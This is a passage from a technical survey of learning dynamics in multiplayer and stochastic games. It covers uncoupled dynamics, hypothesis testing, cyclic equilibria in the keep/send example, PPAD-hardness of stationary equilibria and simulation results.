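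If only a_3 changes, from 1 to 1.5, the equilibrium moves to (0.6, ½, ½), where a successful rule must leave player 1 at rest. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at (0.6, ½, ½) in the original game. The same reasoning works for every value of x_1 near ½. So in the original game, a small change in x_1 alone from equilibrium leaves player 1 at rest, and the corresponding diagonal entry of the matrix of derivatives is 0.

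By symmetry, all three diagonal entries are 0. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues add to 0 and cannot all have negative real parts. This contradicts the stability requirement.

The class excludes ordinary fictitious play because best responses are discontinuous, and it excludes smoothed fictitious play at a fixed temperature because its rest points are generally Nash distributions instead of equilibria. The games of Shapley and Jordan are separate counterexamples to convergence for these rules. The theorem also limits learning in stochastic games, because a one-state game is a stochastic game.

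The convergence results for special classes of games are consistent with the impossibility theorem for uncoupled dynamics. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that restricting the class of games gives players information about one another's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for instance, a player's own payoff table determines the opponent's.

### Adding memory

The theorem assumes that a player's state contains only the current strategy. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) lets each player store additional numbers, such as a smoothed record of past payoffs. The gap between current payoffs and this record shows which way payoffs are moving, so the player can respond to a forecast and start adjusting its strategy before the cycle turns.

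Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to it from nearby starting points, even if the payoffs change slightly. But for every such rule, there is a game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium to which the rule fails to converge. A designer would therefore have to know the game, at least roughly, to choose the right rule. To reach the mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two coordination game, the rule must itself be unstable, which they consider unsuitable for a model of learning.

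### Random search and hypothesis testing

Players who move at random can search for an equilibrium and stop when they find one, but no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each knows only their own payoffs. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) solves this problem for pure equilibria with a rule that remembers two rounds. If no player changed action between those rounds, and a player's own action was a best response, the player repeats it. Otherwise the player chooses uniformly at random. Once the players have repeated an equilibrium, they play it in every later round. From any other position, they have a positive chance of repeating an equilibrium within three rounds, so they eventually do so with probability one. No stationary uncoupled rule with a memory of one round can guarantee this.

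The drawback is the length of the search. If one of N action profiles is an equilibrium, the players must play it by chance twice in a row, which takes roughly N² rounds. That is about 90 rounds for two players with three actions each and about a million for ten players with two actions each.

Mixed equilibria take far longer to find. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, the players look for a block of K action profiles whose frequencies form an approximate equilibrium, and they recognise it when the block repeats exactly. For two players with three actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound on K gives blocks of 60 rounds for an error of 0.2. Random play repeats a given block of that length with probability 9⁻⁶⁰, so the first repetition takes on the order of 10⁵⁷ rounds.

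Hypothesis testing replaces the exact repetition with a statistical test. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced it in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and plays a smoothed best response to it. After enough observations, the player tests the hypothesis and replaces it with a random new one if it is implausible. When both hypotheses are roughly right, each player responds well to the other's actual strategy, so their strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

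In *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006), players do not observe their opponents. Each player keeps one mixed strategy for a long "day" but occasionally tries a random action. If some action did clearly better in these trials than the strategy did in the other rounds, the player draws a new strategy at random for the next day. In any finite two-player game, with suitable parameters, play at each sufficiently late time is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. Play does not converge, because an unlucky sample sometimes makes a player abandon a good strategy. It is near equilibrium most of the time because the players take less time to find an equilibrium than to leave it.

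Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, extend the approach to any number of players and influence which equilibrium the players reach. A player whose hypothesis passes the test may still draw a new one, with a probability that falls as the player's payoff rises, so the least satisfied player is the most likely to disturb an equilibrium. If all players are equally sensitive to payoffs, then as this exploration becomes rare, play concentrates on approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player's payoff is highest.

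Testing also takes many rounds. Suppose that two players have three actions each and that every wrong hypothesis misses the test's tolerance by at least 0.1. The sufficient test length in Yang and Wu's paper is then about 4,600 rounds for an error probability of 0.001. If players consider only probabilities in multiples of 0.1, each has 66 hypotheses, so there are 4,356 pairs to search.

### One bit of communication

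Random search wastes time because the players cannot tell one another when they are satisfied. In Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, they can. The method applies to general stochastic games, and the players see only the state, their own actions and their own payoffs. They explore in phases of fixed length:

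1. Each player draws a pure stationary strategy at random and follows it throughout the phase, apart from a small probability ε of a random action.
2. From the payoffs received, each player estimates the value of this strategy and of a best response to the others.
3. A player whose strategy falls short of a best response by more than a set tolerance sends the bit for "discontent". Any other player sends "content" with a probability that rises with their payoff, and "discontent" otherwise.
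4. If everyone is content, each player adds one to the count for the strategy they used.

After exploring, each player commits to the strategy with the highest count. Counts tend to be higher for better equilibria because the players' probabilities of sending "content" multiply. If the goal is to maximise the sum of payoffs, player i sends "content" with probability ξ^(C_i − U_i), where U_i is the player's payoff, C_i is an upper bound on it and ξ is between 0 and 1. The probability that all players send "content" is ξ raised to the sum of the differences C_i − U_i. With ξ = 0.1, this happens ten times as often at an equilibrium whose total payoff is higher by 1.

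Kiremitci and colleagues measure performance by regret, the accumulated shortfall in total payoff compared with the best equilibrium. The expected regret after T rounds is at most

C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃εT.

The last term grows in proportion to T, so the average shortfall per round may not go to zero, but choosing a small ε keeps it small. A second version mixes exploration with playing the current best strategy and has a bound of the same form.

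The guarantee assumes that at least one pure equilibrium within the players' tolerances exists, that one such equilibrium is strictly the best, and that the phases are long enough for accurate estimates. Each player counts only their own strategies, so the best equilibrium must be approved more often than all the others combined. With ten equilibria and a gap of 0.1 between the best two, ξ must be below 10⁻¹⁰, which makes unanimous approval rare.

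The players must also start and end phases together. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of states. If two players each have three actions in each of ten states, there are about 3.5 billion pairs of pure strategies, and the prescribed amount of exploration grows with the square of the number of pairs.

The method cannot help in the example with states Z and C, which has no pure stationary equilibrium. For every pair of actions the players could fix at Z, at least one player earns 0 in total and could earn 4/3 by switching. No player can earn more than 4/3 there, so a tolerance large enough to admit even one pair would admit all of them.

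### Stability conditions

Another approach restricts the equilibrium instead of the payoffs or the control of transitions. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies games in which each player has a private state influenced only by their own actions. Payoffs may depend on everyone's states and actions, and players care about their long-run average payoff. Each player observes only their own state and payoff, and updates after every round without a shared clock.

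For arbitrary payoffs, Etesami proves that the players' average regret shrinks at a rate of about T^(−1/2). Joint play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint play from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed alternative. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because the players' actions may be correlated. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which is an obstacle to any general guarantee of reaching one.

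Etesami proves that, under global variational stability, the strategies the players actually use converge to a stationary approximate Nash equilibrium with arbitrarily high probability, but gives no rate of convergence. In its usual form, this condition requires that at every strategy profile, the directions in which the players would individually like to move, taken together, point towards the equilibrium.

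The condition is hard to satisfy when players mix. In a two-player, one-state game with a fully mixed equilibrium, let d be the row player's deviation from equilibrium and e the column player's. The combined pull away from the equilibrium is d·(X + Y)e, and the condition requires that it never be positive. Replacing e with −e reverses its sign, so it must always be 0. The common part of the game then has no effect on the players' incentives, and the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. Shapley's game is not equivalent to a zero-sum game, so it fails the condition.

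## Stationary equilibria in turn-taking general-sum games

Two players choose at the same time in Shapley's game, but in a turn-taking game only one player has a choice in each state, so every stage game reduces to that player picking their best action. If payoffs are zero-sum, both players have optimal strategies that are stationary and never randomise, as Shapley noted in 1953. But with general payoffs, the only stationary equilibrium may require both players to randomise, and working backwards from a final round may never lead to it.

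### The keep/send game

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, give an example with two players and two states. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The player whose turn it is can keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other state. Both players have a discount factor of ¾.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Keep | Send |
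|---|---|---|
| **State 1** (player 1 chooses) | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **State 2** (player 2 chooses) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player's largest payoff is 3, which player 1 gets when player 2 keeps and player 2 gets when player 1 sends.

If both players use stationary strategies that don't randomise, one of them can always gain by changing strategy. A player who always chooses to keep in their own state earns 1/(1 − ¾) = 4 in total, so any other strategy must earn more than 4 to be better.

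| If the other player always | the best reply is | because sending forever is worth |
|---|---|---|
| keeps (player 2) | player 1 sends | 9 |
| sends (player 1) | player 2 sends | 5.14 |
| sends (player 2) | player 1 keeps | 0 |
| keeps (player 1) | player 2 keeps | 0 |

Following the replies down the table leads back to the first row.

So at least one player must randomise in a stationary equilibrium. A player randomises only if both actions are equally good for them, which happens at just one value of the other player's sending probability. That value is strictly between 0 and 1, so the other player randomises too.

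Let player 1 send with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1 is indifferent, so state 1 is worth the same to player 1 as keeping forever, which is 4. Sending must also be worth 4, so ¾ of the value of state 2 is 4, and state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1. In state 2, player 1 expects 3 + ¾ × 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and ¾ × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. Therefore

7(1 − q) + 3q = 16/3, so q = 5/12.

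By the same reasoning, player 2 values state 2 at 4 and state 1 at 16/3. In state 1, player 2 expects ¾ × 16/3 = 4 if player 1 keeps and 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends, so

4(1 − p) + 6p = 16/3, so p = 2/3.

These are the probabilities that Zinkevich and colleagues report. They also prove that the stationary equilibrium is unique in every two-player turn-taking game with two states, at most two actions, deterministic transitions and no deterministic stationary equilibrium.

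### Backward induction on the game

If the game ends after a fixed number of rounds, both players keep in the last round, because 1 is better than 0. With more rounds to come, keeping gives player 1 a payoff of 1 plus ¾ of the next-round value of state 1, while sending gives ¾ of the next-round value of state 2. Player 1 therefore sends when state 2 is worth over 4/3 more than state 1, and player 2 sends when state 1 is worth over 4/3 more than state 2.

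The middle columns below show how much more the other player's state will be worth in the next round.

| Rounds to come | Extra value to player 1 of state 2 | Extra value to player 2 of state 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | send | keep |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | send | send |
| 3 | −2.25 | 1.5 | keep | send |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 5 | 1.25 | −1 | keep | keep |
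| 6 | 2.94 | −1.75 | send | keep |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | send | send |
| 8 | −2.25 | 1.5 | keep | send |

With one round to come, for example, player 1 compares 3 in state 2 with 1 in state 1, and the difference of 2 is enough for player 1 to send. Each row follows from the row above it. The row for 7 rounds is the same as the row for 2, so the choices repeat every five rounds forever, and each cycle includes keep/keep in two consecutive rounds.

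Lengthening the horizon therefore never produces a stationary strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the iteration, started from values of zero, doesn't converge to the equilibrium values, regardless of which equilibrium it selects in each stage game. The selection rule makes no difference in this example because no comparison in the table is a tie.

### Cyclic equilibria

The repeating choices form an equilibrium of the infinite game if the players can follow a clock. The number of remaining rounds falls as play proceeds, so the order of play is keep/keep, keep/keep, keep/send, send/send, send/keep, after which the sequence repeats. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium, which is a finite sequence of stationary strategy profiles that the players repeat in a fixed order, such that no player gains by deviating at any stage.

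From any starting state, play soon settles into a five-round loop. Player 2 keeps for three rounds, during which player 1 earns 9 and player 2 earns 3. Player 2 then sends, and player 1 immediately sends back, which gives player 2 another 3. The long-run averages are therefore 1.8 a round for player 1 and 1.2 for player 2, compared with about 1.21 and 1.13 in the stationary equilibrium.

This exchange is possible because actions can depend on the stage of the cycle. Player 2 sends play to state 1 because player 1 will send it back at once, and player 1 sends it back because player 2 will then keep for three rounds. A stationary strategy can't have player 2 keep three times and then send, because it uses the same probabilities on every visit to state 2. In a cyclic equilibrium, a player's action depends only on the state and the stage of the cycle, whereas in strategies such as tit-for-tat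 it depends on what the other player did before.

A second example, in slides by Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, has a discount factor of 2/3. Players A and B each choose in their own state, and can send the game to the other or quit, which ends it. If A quits, A gets 1 and B loses 2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B loses 1. In the stationary equilibrium each player sends with probability 3/8. There is also a cyclic equilibrium with four stages:

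| Stage | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | quits | sends |
| 2 | sends | sends |
| 3 | sends | quits |
| 4 | quits | quits |

In stage 1, B could quit and lose 1 immediately. If B sends instead, A sends back in stage 2 and B quits in stage 3, so B loses 1 two rounds later, which discounting reduces to 4/9.

Approximate cyclic equilibria exist in every finite discounted game. The values in backward induction are bounded, so they eventually come close to earlier values. If values k rounds apart differ by at most d, then no player can gain more than dγ/(1 − γ^k) by deviating from a cycle that repeats the k strategy profiles between them. When several players act at once, the profiles may need a referee who recommends actions. Zinkevich and colleagues leave open how long the cycle may be and how many passes it takes to find one.

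### What the Q-function leaves out

Many learning methods estimate the Q-function and then derive strategies from it. In the keep/send game, the Q-function of the stationary equilibrium is:

| Q-function (player 1, player 2) | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** (player 1 chooses) | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **State 2** (player 2 chooses) | 7, 4 | 3, 4 |

In each state, the player who chooses is indifferent, so any mixture is a best response in the stage game. The equilibrium mixture is the one that makes the other player indifferent in the other state, and the table doesn't determine it.

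Greenwald and colleagues show this by changing two payoffs. If player 1 receives x instead of 0 for sending, and 3 + x instead of 3 when player 2 keeps, the Q-function stays the same, but player 2's equilibrium probability of sending becomes 5/12 + x/3.

| x | Player 2 sends with probability | Value of state 2 to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | 1/4 | 6 |
| 0 | 5/12 | 16/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 4 |

When x is 1, for instance, sending gives player 1 an extra 1 now. But player 2 sends more often, which makes state 2 worth 4/3 less, or 1 less after discounting, so the two changes cancel. Even a perfect estimate of the Q-function therefore doesn't determine whether player 2 should send a quarter or three quarters of the time. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any optimal strategies for the stage games also form an optimal stationary strategy for the whole game.

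Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that learners might avoid the problem by also storing the state values. This works in this game because player 1's value for state 2 is 7 − 4q, which determines q. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) shows that it works for all two-player turn-taking games. Given the players' state values in some stationary equilibrium, linear programming finds strategies that produce them, so the hard part is finding the values.

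### What the epoch algorithm would learn

Sayin's epoch algorithm should converge in the keep/send game for each fixed number of remaining rounds, though this is an inference from his proof. The theorem as stated does not cover the game because the stage payoffs are neither zero-sum nor identical-interest. But only one player makes a decision in each stage game, and the other player cannot influence their own payoff. Each stage game is therefore strategically equivalent to one in which both players receive the decision-maker's payoff, so the backward induction still works.

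But the limits need not approach a stationary strategy. At a temperature near zero, they are the choices in the backward-induction table, which repeat every five rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, player 1's limiting probability of sending still swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 as the number of remaining rounds increases.

More smoothing can damp the cycle. When the smoothed backward induction is linearised around its stationary solution, small deviations grow at temperatures below about 0.55 and die out above it. At that temperature, the players send with probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.40 in the stationary solution, instead of 0.67 and 0.42. Smoothing a choice between two actions can also lower a player's payoff by up to about 0.15 compared with the better action. The players would therefore reach a stationary strategy only if it were noticeably inaccurate.

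### Computing a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard

One family of methods fails on the keep/send game, but the game is easy to solve by hand. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove a result about all methods when the number of states is large. The result concerns the complexity class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

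PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists and the task is to find it. Its defining problem uses a directed graph in which every node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. The graph is too large to write down, but a short program computes any node's neighbours. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the path from the given node has to end, but following it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-round, two-player game with general payoffs is PPAD-hard.

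Daskalakis and colleagues study coarse correlated equilibria, in which a referee may correlate the players' actions. This is the weaker goal that Etesami's learners approach. In a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, the referee's probabilities depend only on the current state. Linear programming finds coarse correlated equilibria of one-round games quickly, so one might expect them to be easier to find than Nash equilibria in stochastic games too.

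In a turn-taking game, however, the referee has nothing to coordinate, because only one player has a choice in each state. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is then equivalent to a Nash equilibrium, so if stationary Nash equilibria of these games are hard to find, stationary coarse correlated equilibria are too. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that for some constant ε, it is PPAD-hard to find stationary strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, even with two players and a discount factor of ½.

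That theorem is about strategies that are nearly optimal from every starting state. If the starting state is random and only the average gain from deviating must be small, an algorithm could choose badly in a small fraction of the states. For this weaker requirement, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness only for an accuracy that shrinks in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of states. For a constant accuracy, they rely on an unproved conjecture, called "PCP for PPAD", about the circuit problem in their proof.

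PPAD-hardness implies that equilibria are hard to find only if some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. PPAD-hardness does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long logic problems take to solve that OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026.

The theorem also limits how fast players can learn. If every player's rule is quick to compute, a single computer can simulate all of them. Rules that reached an approximate stationary equilibrium of every turn-taking game within polynomially many rounds would then give a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD, possibly a randomised one. This holds even if the players share their payoff functions, a case that the impossibility theorem for uncoupled dynamics doesn't cover. But the limit does not exclude rules that converge more slowly.

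### How the reduction works

The proof starts from a problem about generalised circuits. A generalised circuit consists of nodes, each holding a number between 0 and 1, and gates that relate these numbers. For example, a gate can make one node the weighted sum of two others, or compare two nodes. The gates may form loops, so there may be no order in which to compute the numbers. A consistent assignment always exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, even if every gate may be off by a small constant.

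Daskalakis and colleagues turn each node into a state where one player chooses between actions 0 and 1. The probability of action 1 represents the node's number. For each gate, they add a small group of states and payoffs, called a gadget, that enforces the gate in any approximate equilibrium.

A gadget that copies the number at an input state to an output state needs one helper state:

- In the helper state, a player chooses whether to visit the input or the output. The player earns a reward if the action there is 1, and so visits whichever state has the higher probability of action 1.
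- In the output state, action 1 ends the game and action 0 leads to the helper state. The output's controller earns a reward there if the helper chooses the output, and pays a penalty if it chooses the input.

Suppose the output's probability is higher than the input's. The helper then chooses the output, so the output's controller wants to reach the helper state and always plays action 0. The output's probability is then 0, which can't be higher than the input's. If the output's probability is lower, the helper chooses the input, and the output's controller avoids the penalty by always playing action 1. The output's probability is then 1, which can't be lower than the input's. So the two must be approximately equal. As in the keep/send game, a player randomises because the other player's response to any definite choice would make a different choice better.

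If a different player controls each state, joining the gadgets is straightforward, but the number of players grows with the circuit. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) proved hardness for that case at about the same time in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*. With only two players, if one controls all the helper states and two gates read the same node, the gates may require that player to receive different payoffs for the same action. Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit to avoid this conflict.

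Hansen and Nie found a much simpler reduction from a problem called Pure-Circuit, whose nodes take only the values 0, 1 or undetermined. A NOT gate, for instance, is a state where a player can either visit the input state or take a fixed payoff. Visiting gives a higher payoff than the fixed one if the input is 1 and a lower payoff if it is 0. Visiting is action 0 and taking the fixed payoff is action 1, so the player's choice is the opposite of the input. The resulting games have two players who strictly alternate, at most two actions per state and a discount factor of ½. With payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an equilibrium to any accuracy better than about 0.0006 a round is PPAD-hard.

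They also prove that the two-player problem belongs to PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. It follows that every two-player turn-taking game with rational payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities. This fails with three players: Hansen and Nie construct a game in which three players take turns to stop or pass, and in its only stationary equilibrium each passes with an irrational probability of about 0.919, which involves √2. With four players, computing an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, a problem for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

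Restricting the states in which each player earns payoffs can make the problem easy. Jin and colleagues consider turn-taking games in which each player receives payoffs in only one state, which that player controls, and the payoffs there never change sign. Such a game always has a stationary equilibrium without randomisation, and letting players improve their strategies in turn finds an approximate one in polynomial time. The keep/send game is not in this class, because each player earns 3 in the state the other controls.

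### Strategies that depend on time

The problem also becomes easy if strategies may depend on the number of rounds played as well as the state. In a turn-taking game, backward induction only has to find one player's best action in each state and round. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so a table covering finitely many rounds is enough. In the keep/send game, a player's total payoff is at most 12, so payoffs after round 25 are worth at most 12 × 0.75^25, or about 0.009. If the players follow a 25-round backward induction and then play arbitrarily, neither can gain more than that by deviating.

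If several players act at once, each step of backward induction requires finding an equilibrium of a one-round game. With general payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, but finding a coarse correlated equilibrium can be done by linear programming. Time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria are therefore tractable in every discounted stochastic game, even though stationary ones are not. In the published version of their paper, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023) argue that the time-dependent version is the right target for learning.

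Computing such an equilibrium requires knowing the game, so Daskalakis and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for players who do not know it. The players work backwards from the last round. At each round and state, every player uses a bandit algorithm, which chooses actions based on the payoffs of those already tried. The learning algorithm assigns the highest possible value to states the players have rarely reached, which encourages the players to visit them. When a new strategy reaches such a state often enough, the players save the strategy so they can return to that state, then repeat the whole procedure. They stop when the latest strategy no longer reaches new states with significant probability.

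The players need not communicate while learning, but they need a shared source of random bits to replay the correlated strategies. The number of sampled plays of the game grows like

S³A/((1 − γ)^10 ε³),

up to constants and logarithms, where A is the largest number of actions any player has. It does not grow exponentially with the number of players, unlike in earlier methods for this kind of equilibrium. The bound is still very large. With ten states, three actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and the hidden factors set to 1, it is 3 × 10^16 plays.

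### Zero-sum turn-taking games

Computing a stationary equilibrium of a turn-taking game is easier when payoffs are zero-sum, and the known bounds improved sharply in late 2026. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick had already shown in 2013 that strategy iteration, in which players repeatedly switch to better actions, takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor γ. Their bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), so it increases without limit as γ approaches 1, and it does not cover games with long-run average payoffs.

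*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a quasipolynomial algorithm for the long-run average case in October 2026. Its running time is 2 raised to a multiple of the squared logarithm of the input length, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Andersson and Miltersen had already shown that the average and discounted problems can be converted into each other in polynomial time, so a quasipolynomial bound also holds for discounted games, however close the discount factor is to 1.

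In November 2026, Lu and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for games with a fixed number k of random states, where chance, not a player, determines the next state. Their algorithm takes at most N^{O(2^k)} operations, where N measures the size of the game, and this bound does not depend on the size of the payoffs. The algorithm removes one random state at a time by replacing it with a final payoff of unknown size and then finding the size that matches the original game. Each removal roughly doubles the exponent. With no random states, as in a zero-sum version of the keep/send game, the algorithm is polynomial.

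## Numerical experiments

The convergence theorems describe play after infinitely many rounds, in classes of games narrow enough for the proofs to work. Researchers can use simulations to study play over a finite number of rounds and in games that no theorem covers.

### Random zero-sum and identical-interest games

Donmez and colleagues tested the actor-dual-critic method, in which players see only their own payoffs, on a two-player zero-sum game and a three-player identical-interest game, one from each class its theorems cover. Both games had three states, three actions per player, a discount factor of 0.8 and randomly drawn payoffs of size at most 1. Each run lasted 10 million rounds, and the published curves average 10 runs. In round k, the fast critic's step size was (k + 1)^(−0.60), the actor's was (k + 1)^(−0.95), and the slow critic's was 10/(k + 1), capped at 1. The exploration rate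 ε was 0.002.

The curves plot the Nash gap, the largest amount any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. With these settings, the theorems guarantee that the gap eventually falls to 0.1 or less, where no discounted total can exceed 5. In both games it fell below 0.1 within the 10 million rounds of the run. The theorems give no bound on how long this takes, so the experiments add evidence that 10 million rounds are enough for games of this size. The gap is computed from the players' current strategies, but the actor's step sizes are close to 1/k, so each current strategy is nearly an average of past replies. The Nash gap also does not show which equilibrium the three partners reached, or whether it was a good one.

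Donmez and colleagues also tested two competing rules and found comparable performance. In the zero-sum game they used decentralised Q-learning, which has no actor, so they measured the gap of the players' average play. In the identical-interest game they used a rule that Maheshwari and colleagues designed for Markov potential games.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the new method used slow-critic steps ten times as large as those of the competing methods, which used the 1/(k + 1) steps assumed in the theorems. In the simplest case, with a single state, one action, a fixed payoff and a fast critic that tracks perfectly, about 3 per cent of the initial error in the value remains after 10 million rounds with steps of 1/(k + 1), compared with less than a trillionth with steps ten times as large. The effect on strategies is probably much smaller, since an error that is the same in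 every state doesn't affect anyone's choices, but readers can't tell from the curves how much of the difference is due to the learning rule and how much to the step sizes.

The temperature matters in the same way. Decentralised Q-learning started at a temperature of 10,000, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/k towards a limit of 0.0002. It was still 10 after a thousand rounds and 1 after ten thousand, so early play was close to random. By the last round it was 0.0012, six times the limit.

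The new method also has an awkward early phase. Its fast critic takes larger steps for rarely chosen actions, and for a long-neglected action, whose probability is 0.002/3, the step is 1,500 times larger. That step stays above 1 until about round 200,000. In round 10,000 it is about 6, so an estimate that was 0.1 too low would end up 0.5 too high, even with no noise in the payoff. The theorems still hold because this phase lasts only finitely many rounds. It takes up 2 per cent of a run of 10 million rounds, but it would last for the whole of a run of 100,000 rounds.

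### One learning speed or two

Baudin and Laraki point out that using the same speed for beliefs and values is of practical interest. They support this with theorems, but don't run simulations comparing one speed with two. Their formulas are simple enough to work out part of that comparison by hand.

The value estimates are weighted averages of past expected payoffs. In the one-speed case the weights are equal, so the first expected payoff has a weight of one millionth after a million rounds. In the two-speed case the weight on round k is proportional to 1/k, and the first expected payoff still has a weight of 7 per cent. Discounting makes early errors last longer, because each expected payoff includes the previous value estimate. With one state, one action and a discount factor of 0.8, about 5 per cent of the initial error remains after a million rounds at one speed, and about 48 per cent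 at two.

That favours a single speed when interests are identical, but in zero-sum games a single speed can leave an error. *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* shows that this error is at most Dβ, where β is the speed of the values relative to the beliefs and D is a constant that depends on the game. It suggests halving β whenever the players are close enough to equilibrium for the current β. A simulation could estimate how large the error is in typical games, which would show whether a slower second speed is worth using.

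### Value iteration on random general-sum games

Zinkevich and colleagues, who devised the keep/send game, also tested how common such games are. For every state and action profile, they drew each player's payoff as a random whole number from 0 to 99 and picked a random next state, which stayed fixed for the whole game. The discount factor was 0.75. They then ran value iteration, the backward induction that cycles in the keep/send game. Value iteration requires knowing the whole game, so these experiments leave out the noise of learning.

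After 1,000 passes, they counted a game as having reached a stationary equilibrium if no value changed by more than 0.0001 in the last pass, and a cyclic equilibrium if the values repeated to the same accuracy with a period of at most 100. By their bound, a player who deviates from such a strategy gains at most 0.0003, out of a total that can be as high as 396.

The first set of games was turn-taking, with two to five states and two to ten actions for the player whose turn it was. The sample had 1,000 games of each size, 36,000 in all. Value iteration found a cycle in 99.99 per cent of them, counting a stationary equilibrium as a cycle of length one. In a minority of games it did not find a stationary equilibrium. Of these, 48 per cent had no stationary equilibrium without randomisation, and the rest had one that value iteration missed. Games without one made up as much as 5 per cent of the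 sample, so the keep/send game is unusual but not extremely rare.

The second set had 100 games of each size, with two players moving simultaneously, two or three actions each and up to ten states. A stage game may now have several equilibria, so Zinkevich and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting one. The rule that picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff led to a cycle about 99 per cent of the time. The rules found stationary equilibria less often as the number of states grew. With ten states and three actions, none of the eight found one in 26 per cent of the games (standard error about 4 percentage points).

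In both sets, the test used the current values, without averaging over passes. When these values cycle, so do the current strategies. The results describe typical small games with deterministic transitions and one discount factor. They provide little evidence about the large games in the PPAD-hardness proofs, whose states are connected in ways that random draws would almost never produce.

### No-regret learning in the keep/send game

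In the stationary equilibrium of the keep/send game, player 1 sends with probability 2/3. Value iteration can't find this equilibrium, but Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, report learning rules that can. In each state, a player runs a separate no-regret algorithm, whose average payoff eventually matches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The algorithm's payoffs are Q-values, which the player updates using both players' current strategies, so the players must know the game and see each other's strategies. Kash and colleagues proved that the average Q-values converge to the correct ones when there is only one player, but for games they had only experiments.

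The experiments use six algorithms. Multiplicative weights applies the logit rule to cumulative payoffs, and its optimistic version counts the latest payoff more than once. Regret matching chooses each action with probability proportional to how much better it would have done so far. The other three are variants of regret matching, including Kash and colleagues' RM++, which adds up only the positive part of each round's regret.

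| Algorithm in each state | Player 1's average probability of sending | Player 1's current probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, regret matching | settles above 2/3 | cycles |
| Regret matching+, discounted regret matching | settles above 2/3, but closer to it | cycles |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, RM++ | settles at 2/3 | converges to 2/3 |

The average Q-values approached those of the stationary equilibrium under all six algorithms. Four of the algorithms still learned the wrong strategy, as one would expect in a game whose Q-function doesn't determine the equilibrium mixture.

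Averaging fails here even though it works in zero-sum games with one state. Kash and colleagues give the example of a state where one action pays 1 in odd rounds and the other pays 1 in even rounds. A player who mixes evenly has no regret when every round counts equally. But if the other players bring the game to this state only in odd rounds, the first action is always better. In the keep/send game, when one player sends determines when the other gets to choose, so the timing of play matters, and an average strategy doesn't preserve that timing.

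In the keep/send game, whether the current strategy converged, and how fast, depended on how many times the optimistic algorithm counted the latest payoff. The strategy did not converge when the algorithm counted that payoff twice, as in the theory for one-round zero-sum games, but it did when the algorithm counted it three or more times.

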